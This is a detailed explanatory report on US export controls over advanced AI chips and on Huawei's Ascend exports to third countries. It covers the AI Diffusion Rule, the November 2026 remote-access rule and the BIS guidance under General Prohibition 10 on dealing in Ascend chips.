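# Huawei Ascend exports and the prospect of rival AI compute supply blocs

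## AI chips and the strategy of withholding them

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones, also designs artificial intelligence chips under the name Ascend. China is its main market, but it has looked for buyers abroad since 2025. The US government tries to influence who can build powerful AI by deciding which foreign companies and governments may buy the most advanced American AI chips, in what numbers and on what conditions. Huawei's efforts to export matter to this policy because withholding American chips is effective only if the buyer cannot get comparable ones elsewhere.

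### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A modern model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and it produces an answer by multiplying and adding enormous tables of them. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor that does a few at a time. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines accelerators by this capacity for parallel calculation. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) trace the present era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began training their systems on GPUs.

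People in the field call the processing capacity available for AI "compute", and they often measure it in units of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI does so in its database *AI Chip Sales* by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By that measure, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI warns that the unit is based on specifications and that real performance can differ from them, which matters for any comparison between Nvidia and Huawei.

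One chip, or even a few hundred, will not train a leading model. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gives a useful example. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites an estimate that the company xAI used about 6.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A single H100 would therefore need

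6.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or roughly 20,000 years. xAI had a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. At the H100's peak rate, that many chips would finish in a little over five weeks, though real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

During training, the chips in a cluster must keep exchanging intermediate results, and they sit idle while they wait for data. The speed of the links between chips therefore limits the whole cluster, as does the speed of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside each processor that feeds it data. A supplier that wants to compete for training has to offer good networking and software along with the chips.

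Training sets a model's weights, and inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, but a popular service runs many copies, and most of the world's AI compute goes to inference. Separate requests can go to separate groups of chips, so weak processors and slow links hamper inference less than training. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic ones for inference. A foreign government that wants chatbots for its ministries may need chips only for inference.

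### Why a government can withhold them

Unlike algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them a convenient point of control. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power; 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Owners can keep others from using their chips, officials can count chips and measure their performance, and very few companies can make them.

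Export policy relies mostly on that last property. Egan puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at about 90 percent. Nvidia owns no leading-edge factory. It sends its designs to foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies, and mainly to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The memory comes from Micron in the United States and from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. American design software, intellectual property and manufacturing equipment are used throughout the supply chain.

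The United States does not own the chip supply chain, so its control depends on other governments' consent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names the United States and its allies Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries that matter. In 2019 American diplomats persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. That decision still hampers Chinese chipmakers. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) places them several generations behind in advanced lithography.

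### Licences, lists and the reach of American law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on chip exports. These rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods with possible military uses. The EAR require a BIS licence for a transaction when the item, destination, recipient or intended use falls into a controlled category. BIS may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Advanced AI chips mostly fall into category 3A090. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that performance thresholds define this category.

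BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, citing national security. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the thresholds, and BIS rewrote the thresholds a year later.

The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule also matter for Huawei. The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to goods made outside the United States with certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use such equipment, so American law can cover a chip that never enters the United States.

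When BIS added a group of Chinese chip developers to the Entity List in October 2023, it also applied the foreign direct product rule to them. Foundries then needed a BIS licence to send these companies even chips the companies had designed themselves (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*).

American export law also applies to chips after they are sold. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, quote the US government's phrase "the law follows the goods", which means that a foreign dealer who resells a controlled chip to a forbidden customer also breaks American law. Such dealers are hard to catch. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 GPUs into China in 2024, and one shipment that journalists uncovered was worth almost twice the $57 million that BIS then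 spent on enforcement in a year. She also writes that Huawei illegally obtained more than 2.9 million advanced chips from TSMC through a shell company.

Buyers whom American officials have refused can still get chips through smuggling or from a rival supplier, but the two problems call for different remedies. More inspectors and better tracking would reduce smuggling but would do little about a Chinese company that openly sells its own chips. The US government has tried to curb those sales too, through guidance that BIS issued in May 2025 on dealings in Ascend chips.

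### Four aims in third countries

Denial-based compute governance means withholding chips, or attaching conditions to their supply, to shape who can develop or use advanced AI and on what terms. A government can regulate data centres on its own territory, and denial also gives it influence over data centres outside it, because their operators need its chips.

The United States has mostly refused to let China buy its AI chips, with exceptions such as Nvidia's H200, whose sale President Trump eventually allowed. Its policy is more complicated towards third countries, meaning those other than the United States and China that import their AI chips. American officials want these countries to buy American chips, and they use their control over supply for four separate purposes.

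One purpose of withholding chips is to prevent large-scale training by unwelcome actors. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet for a short-lived chip export framework known as the AI Diffusion Rule, refers to "keeping frontier training at home". These actors need not be enemies. Egan describes a worry that a country with plentiful energy and capital might import enough chips to suddenly overtake the United States, and she recommends safeguards against this even for American partners in the Gulf.

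American officials also use supply to impose security and reporting duties on buyers. Copying a model's weights is enough to steal the model, so an American company whose model runs in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur needs the data centre there to be secure. BIS already gives some foreign data centres advance approval to receive chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that the operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year in return. American officials could not demand such records from an operator that had bought nothing American.

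The third purpose is to keep Chinese firms from using American chips abroad. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company takes delivery. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that BIS restated the requirement in May 2026, after exporters had begun to doubt whether it still applied. A Chinese developer can also rent time on chips someone else owns. Avellar and Grunewald still describe extending the EAR to cloud access as a future possibility, so preventing such rentals depends a good deal on the promises that data-centre operators make when they buy chips.

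Finally, chips give American diplomats something to bargain with. The Diffusion Rule would have doubled the chip quota of governments that aligned their export controls and technology security with those of the United States. After the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it negotiated country by country. Egan describes a deal under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Quartz reported that Saudi Arabia was still waiting for final approval of its purchases months after Trump's visit. Egan compares this leverage to American influence over the international payments network SWIFT, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012.

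### The assumption behind all four

Each of these aims depends on the buyer having no adequate alternative. As late as July 2025, Egan wrote that there was no other supply chain for cutting-edge AI. But what counts as adequate differs by aim, and the threshold is much lower for some than for others.

A second supplier of AI chips, one that does not follow the first supplier's restrictions, could weaken American leverage well before it made large-scale training possible for anyone. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of powerful chips, along with fast links and mature software, but a ministry that dislikes American reporting duties needs only enough capacity to run the models it uses. A data-centre operator that turns Chinese tenants away to stay eligible for Nvidia chips would have less reason to do so if it could fill its halls with Ascend chips instead. In diplomacy, a credible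 offer may be enough, since a government can use a Chinese offer to negotiate better American terms without accepting it.

Analysts call it backfill when a rival supplier meets demand that an export restriction has left open. Backfill can be a single order, whereas a supply bloc is a lasting arrangement in which a group of countries gets most of its AI chips, software and cloud services from one power, on that power's terms. Egan thinks early sales could turn into blocs because data centres are expensive to build and refit, and she points to Huawei's history in mobile networks. The British operator BT put the cost of removing Huawei equipment at about $646 million over five years, and Huawei still supplies about 30 percent of the world's telecommunications equipment. The comparison gives her argument some support, but Huawei won that position when it could make as much equipment as customers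 ordered, and AI chips are scarcer.

Withholding chips may also help create the rival supply that would defeat the strategy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that it encourages those excluded to build their own supply chains. Sastry and colleagues record the counterargument that China was working towards independence long before the October 2022 controls. Chinese planning for technological self-sufficiency goes back at least to 2006, which suggests that the controls did not create the motive. They may still have sped up the work, and Huawei's recent growth is the main evidence on that question.

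### Huawei

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, which cut it off from some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery. Huawei turned to Chinese manufacturers and kept developing its Ascend chips. The current generation is the Ascend 950, and the 960 should follow in 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company held about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cites the brokerage Bernstein, which estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had around 40 percent in 2025 and predicted about 8 percent for Nvidia and 50 percent for Huawei in 2026. By October, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though the company admitted that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect.

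Huawei is China's leading AI chipmaker, and The Straits Times describes it as the head of a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese chips together with the software and services around them. Its success at home is weak evidence about its prospects abroad. Chinese customers chose Ascend when American controls had restricted Nvidia's sales and their own government was urging them to buy domestic chips, and Huawei still cannot make enough to satisfy them. A buyer in Riyadh, Cairo or Kuala Lumpur can usually still hope for an American licence, and has to consider whether Huawei would deliver, how well the chips would work, and how the US government might respond. The strategy of withholding chips assumes that such buyers have no adequate alternative, and these considerations bear on whether Huawei gives them one.

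## US rules on American AI chips in third countries

In October 2023, BIS extended its chip export controls from China to several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states, partly out of concern that chips sold there would reach Chinese users. At the start of 2025, a company in Riyadh therefore needed a BIS licence to buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, while a company in Kuala Lumpur usually did not. In countries outside the controls, buyers without a Chinese parent company could order any number of chips.

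Data centre operators receive chips in many batches, so individual licences suit them badly. In October 2024 BIS therefore introduced advance approval for foreign data centres. The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to combine these rules into a worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to any country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the requirement also covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 would have been well above that threshold.

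Exceptions to the requirement divided countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, where companies could keep buying chips without numerical limits. The middle tier covered most of the world, including the Gulf states, Malaysia, Egypt and Brazil. BIS would normally refuse licences for the bottom tier, which was made up of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

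The rule set quotas for middle-tier countries. According to the White House fact sheet, buyers without special status could together import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced GPUs into each country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards the quota, which exempted most universities and hospitals.

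Operators could avoid the country quota by obtaining one of two kinds of trusted status. A company headquartered in the top tier could apply for universal status, which let it build in many countries under a single approval. It had to meet American security standards, keep at least three-quarters of its AI compute in the top tier and place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A company from the middle tier could apply for national status, which allowed it up to 320,000 GPUs in a country over two years.

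The gap between those figures was the main incentive for operators to accept BIS's conditions, which were security measures, reporting and a say in where data centres were located. At the H100's peak rate, 50,000 chips would need about five months for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and a country would have had to pool its entire quota to do it. A single trusted operator could have assembled a larger cluster than the one xAI used.

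### Why the Trump administration dropped it

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The agency argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-rate partners. BIS issued its guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips the same day.

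Technology companies had been arguing for months that quotas would help China. Nvidia called the rule misguided as soon as it appeared. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that middle-tier buyers who could not count on American chips would look to Chinese suppliers, and compared the danger to China's rise in 5G networks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that American partners and allies also protested.

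The argument that US quotas would push buyers to China depended on a Chinese supplier having chips to spare. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the administration's export controls as head of BIS, told a House committee that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. If he was right, a country that found its quota too small in 2025 could not have replaced many American chips with Huawei's. Kessler also cautioned against a false sense of security, since China was catching up quickly. The fear of losing buyers to China made more sense as a forecast for later in the decade.

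### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS promised new rules but did not issue them until November 2026. While US officials negotiated country by country, as they did with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, buyers had no published quota to plan around. They had to apply, wait and accept whatever terms the officials attached.

Exporters were also unsure what the law was, because BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule without removing it from the regulations, where it had replaced some older requirements. At the end of May, BIS (2026) issued guidance that settled the question for Chinese-headquartered buyers, whose licence requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

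BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, allowed case-by-case review of some sales to China but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries. For certain chips, a Chinese developer therefore had a better chance of obtaining a licence for Hangzhou than for Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, next to Singapore.

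Officials considered acting earlier in Southeast Asia. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on a draft rule that would have required licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, because the Commerce Department suspected that smugglers were moving chips through both countries to China. For the first few months, companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping there without a licence. Ten days after the report, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. BIS never issued the draft in that form, but both countries reappeared in the November 2026 rule.

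The administration meanwhile began promoting American technology to the same buyers. An executive order of 23 July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign customers. A package combines chips and servers with data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and federal agencies can support those selected with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. In October 2025 the department was still asking companies how it should define a package and choose among bidders.

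Competition with China was an explicit purpose of the programme. The order's stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, warned that countries would turn to America's rivals if the US did not meet their demand. A buyer might gain cheaper finance and a single supplier responsible for the whole system. But the order required packages to comply with export controls, so selection by the Commerce Department did not remove the need for a licence.

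### The November 2026 rule

BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released in mid-November and which took effect on 19 November. BIS normally writes these rules itself, but its announcement attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster describes wider attention to chip diversion and expectations of tough questions from Congress.

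BIS aimed much of the rule at rented computing. It had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Foreign data centres could therefore lawfully rent American chips to Chinese developers.

#### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

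BIS has not declared every rental of compute an export, but it now requires a licence for some shipments of advanced chips to data centres in any country. The requirement applies when the sender knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS will consider applications case by case.

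The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 16,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

That is a small installation, drawing about a megawatt before cooling. Running at its peak rate, it would need about 27 years to train a model like Grok 4. A limit this low will affect companies that rent chips to run finished models as well as those training new ones, and BIS says it intends to cover both. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as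 one system.

The licence requirement continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting large amounts of capacity to a Chinese company, the owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. American law usually exempts foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that operators cannot rely on that exemption here. BIS also expects data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

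The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. A Chinese video platform can therefore use American chips abroad to rank its videos without this licence, but would need it to train a large language model on the same scale.

Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are open to challenge. An operator could, for instance, cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

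#### Buyers in the five countries

A second requirement applies to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Anyone sending advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them within one, now needs a licence, whether or not the customer has any connection to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

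Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country-based licence requirement if the exporter files reports. Amazon or Microsoft can continue to equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian, Japanese or British operator there would need one. A government ministry's own data centre would not qualify either, so the ministry could avoid the requirement only by using an American company's data centre. The exemption is narrower than the temporary one in the 2025 draft, which also covered companies from friendly countries. It does not extend to other licence requirements, so an American cloud company abroad must still check whether those apply to its Chinese customers.

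BIS also restored licence requirements for the countries it had controlled since 2023. These include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, where buyers have no general exemption like the one for American companies in the five new countries.

#### Foundries, governments and deadlines

Other provisions cover chips that foundries make for outside designers. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, and it has reduced the ways a foundry or packaging company can rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. These provisions could hinder purchases like Huawei's from TSMC, so they could affect rivals' ability to obtain chips as well as buyers' access to American ones.

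BIS also wants foreign governments to help prevent evasion. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could earn a larger quota by cooperating. In the new rule, BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Companies involved could be added to the Entity List.

The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

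### Reactions

Malaysia has the most at stake in Southeast Asia. It attracted RM123.5 billion in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Mustaffa reports that the rule endangers projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI, and that investors and lenders are reassessing their risks.

The Malaysian government was already under pressure over suspected evasion. Four days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). On 18 November he said that operators should comply with the American restrictions. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment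 in the sector since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It also asked American officials about the licences and about services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

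The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that by 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere. Anwar cannot get those investors American chips by objecting, because BIS decides on the licences. His objection would matter more if they could equip their data centres with Chinese chips, or if Malaysia declined to help enforce the rule and accepted the risk of American penalties.

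Singapore's response was more reserved, and it was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that data centres in Thailand could face higher costs and that American cloud companies could gain an advantage over other operators there.

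John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule in a statement about Chinese access to American chips (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). In their statements, neither he nor BIS mentioned Huawei or the possibility that buyers in the five countries might choose Chinese chips instead. BIS did say that the United States was committed to spreading American technology for legitimate commercial use.

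### What a buyer would escape

The American instruments impose different burdens, and a buyer's reasons for considering Huawei depend on which ones it faces.

| Instrument | What the buyer has to accept | What it could avoid with another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | A national quota, or security duties and limits on location in return for trusted status | The quota and the conditions for exceeding it |
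| Case-by-case licensing | An application, a wait and negotiated terms | Delay and political bargaining |
| Draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand, July 2025 (not issued in that form) | A licence, after a temporary exemption for companies from friendly countries | The licence |
| American AI Exports Program | An American package that complies with export controls | Dependence on American suppliers, at the cost of American finance |
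| November 2026 rule, five countries | A licence, unless the buyer is American | The licence and the disadvantage against American rivals |
| November 2026 rule, data centres abroad | Checks on customers and a licence to provide Chinese companies with significant compute | Limits on renting to Chinese companies |

The licence requirement is the rule that matters most to a government that wants a data centre under its own control. Such a government may have no Chinese customers to give up, but in the five countries it still needs American approval for each chip purchase.

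Switching to Ascend chips would free a commercial operator in Johor to serve Chinese companies, but many of them rent capacity abroad because they want Nvidia chips. They can already buy or rent Ascends in China, although shortages there limit supply. If the operator replaced its Nvidia chips, these companies could therefore lose much of their reason to rent from it.

Some operators might try to use both Ascend and Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could, in principle, similarly put Ascend chips in one facility and Nvidia chips in another. It would still have to consider how BIS treats Ascend chips, which BIS addressed in the guidance it issued with the Diffusion Rule's rescission.

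## The May 2025 US guidance on Huawei Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. Its three-page *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies an existing ban to chips that a Chinese company designs and that a buyer in a third country could install without dealing with any Americans. If BIS is right about the law, buyers cannot avoid American export controls by changing supplier.

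The ban is General Prohibition 10 (GP10) of the EAR. It forbids people to deal with an item if they know that someone has violated the EAR, or is about to, in connection with that item. This includes selling, buying, ordering, financing, transporting, storing, using and servicing it. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer in private practice who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, points out in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that a related provision also bans negotiating such dealings. GP10 works rather like laws against receiving stolen goods, under which a buyer's guilt depends on what someone else did earlier and what the buyer knew about it.

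### From the factory to the buyer

BIS has to connect a buyer in a third country with a violation that happened earlier, often inside China. Its argument has five steps:

1. An advanced chip from a Chinese designer probably depends on American technology. Either its engineers used American design software, or the factory used equipment that derives from American technology, or both.
2. The foreign direct product rule therefore probably brings the chip under the EAR, whether the factory is in China or elsewhere.
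3. Making the chip then required BIS licences. The designer needed one to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send the finished chips back to the designer or on to a seller.
4. BIS probably granted no such licence, so someone probably violated the EAR in producing the chip.
5. Anyone who knows this and then buys, uses, finances or services the chip risks breaching GP10.

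The third step applies even when the designer and the factory are both in China, because the EAR also cover transfers within a country. On the fourth step, BIS says only that a violation was likely "unless such authorization was obtained", although it issues the licences and presumably knows whether it issued any for Ascend chips. Lichtenbaum notes that licences for advanced chips are generally not available for China.

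BIS's second argument for requiring a licence rests on the Entity List. Huawei's entry carries a footnote that extends the foreign direct product rule to goods the company orders, buys or helps to produce. Huawei's involvement in developing or producing an Ascend chip could therefore also have triggered a licence requirement.

The argument is strongest for Ascend chips that contain processors from TSMC, which Egan says Huawei obtained illegally through a shell company. For chips made in Chinese factories, BIS relies on the general point that advanced factories use American software and equipment, which was a reasonable assumption in 2025. But the argument would fail at its first step if Huawei could one day design a chip without American software and have it made without American-derived equipment.

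### Presumption and knowledge

BIS presumes that making the Ascend models it names violated the EAR, and it expects anyone who deals with them to show that BIS authorised their production. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) concludes that a company could overcome this presumption in principle but would struggle to in practice. The usual exceptions to licence requirements would not help, because GP10 requires a separate waiver.

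Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur, as Lichtenbaum explains. A buyer therefore cannot avoid liability by choosing not to find out. BIS repeatedly uses the phrase "high probability" in the guidance, probably deliberately. By telling the whole industry that there was a high probability of a violation, BIS made it much harder for companies to claim ignorance.

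BIS had used the same method against Russian aviation. Before 2022, according to Lichtenbaum, GP10 mostly affected companies that discovered their own mistakes and had to stop dealing with the goods until BIS gave them a waiver. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia or Belarus in violation of the EAR. This gave mechanics, fuel suppliers and others notice that servicing those planes could be an offence, wherever they worked. The list grew to hundreds of aircraft.

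The aircraft list is an imperfect precedent for BIS's chip guidance. Each entry on it referred to one identifiable plane and its apparently illegal journey, whereas the chip list covers every unit of a model without evidence about any particular one. The practical effects also differ, because a Russian airline with a Boeing needs parts and services from companies that take American law seriously, while the owner of an Ascend cluster can get most of its maintenance from Huawei, which is already on the Entity List.

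### Which chips are covered

BIS names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. The guidance covers any chip that meets the thresholds of category 3A090 and comes from a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The main 3A090 threshold is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operations. The calculation uses the chip's theoretical peak speed and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the category in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now qualifies. A less powerful chip can also qualify if its TPP is high for its area. BIS later used the same measure in its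 limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

In the roadmap it presented in September 2025, Huawei put the 910C's peak at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore

800 × 16 = 12,800.

That is more than two and a half times the threshold and about four-fifths of the H100's 16,000. The 910C would still meet the threshold at 40 percent of its advertised speed.

The Ascend 950 also qualifies, with a TPP well above the threshold. Huawei's roadmap put it at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 2,000 trillion at 4 bits, and both figures give a TPP of 8,000. The newer chip scores lower than the 910C because doubling speed by halving the number of bits in each operation does not raise TPP. TPP is therefore a poor guide to how well the 950 runs trained models, which often work well at low bit lengths.

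BIS also applies its reasoning about American technology to all 3A090 chips from Chinese designers, so a buyer could not safely treat the 950 as exempt just because the guidance does not name it. The omission might help the buyer a little if officials had to prove that the buyer knew the chip met the criteria, but this would not be difficult to prove because Huawei publishes the specifications.

### What a buyer must check

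BIS advises companies to check with their supplier before doing anything that GP10 covers. The supplier should confirm that authorisation exists both for sending the production technology from the chip's designer to the factory and for sending the chip from the factory to the designer or another supplier.

A buyer of Ascend chips would have to put these questions to Huawei or a reseller. Huawei could answer satisfactorily only if BIS had licensed the kind of production that its controls are meant to prevent. If Huawei said it had no licence or needed none, asking would have worsened the buyer's position, because the buyer would then have direct evidence as well as the public warning. The check gives the buyer a reason not to buy and is unlikely to lead to a safe purchase.

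BIS makes one exception. It promises not to take enforcement action against companies that obtain an individual chip solely to find out what it can do through technical analysis or evaluation, such as destructive testing. A laboratory can therefore cut open a 910C to see who made it. The wording would give little protection to a ministry that wanted to run a few hundred 910Cs for six months before placing a larger order, because a pilot installation does useful work and tests a system rather than an individual chip.

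BIS lists the penalties as imprisonment, fines, loss of export privileges and "other restrictions". Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. For a data-centre operator outside the United States, the more realistic danger may be losing access to American goods, including Nvidia chips and much of the other equipment and software it uses.

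BIS can cause similar damage through the Entity List. The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses that the agency may list a foreign company for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, even if the company has broken no law. The firm compares this power to a "secondary sanction", a penalty for outsiders who do business with a sanctioned party. An operator with a good answer to the five-step argument might therefore still lose its American suppliers.

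### Suppliers, banks and software companies

An Ascend data centre also needs buildings, power, loans, network equipment and software, and many of the companies that provide them have business in the United States. How far GP10 extends to these companies could matter as much as its effect on the buyer. Financing and storing a chip are among the dealings GP10 forbids, so a bank that lends money for the purchase or a company that houses the servers clearly risks violating the rule.

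BIS officials have gone further in meetings with industry groups. According to Lichtenbaum, they said most activities connected to a covered chip would raise a GP10 issue. They gave the example of a company that exports a component which someone else will build into a server containing an Ascend chip. They also said a software company would be "servicing" the chip if it supplied updates that support the chip's use.

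Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this reading unclear. GP10 concerns dealings with the item involved in the violation, here the Ascend chip, and a company that sells a cable or power unit to a server manufacturer arguably does not use or service that chip. He suggests that BIS publish its interpretation and its reasoning. In the meantime, he advises American companies to consider finding out whether their customers use such chips and asking those customers to confirm that they comply with the EAR.

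His objection seems right about the component but less clearly right about software written specifically for the chip. Either way, the uncertainty helps BIS, because a supplier with a small sale at stake has little reason to test the point in court and may refuse the order.

### "Anywhere in the world"

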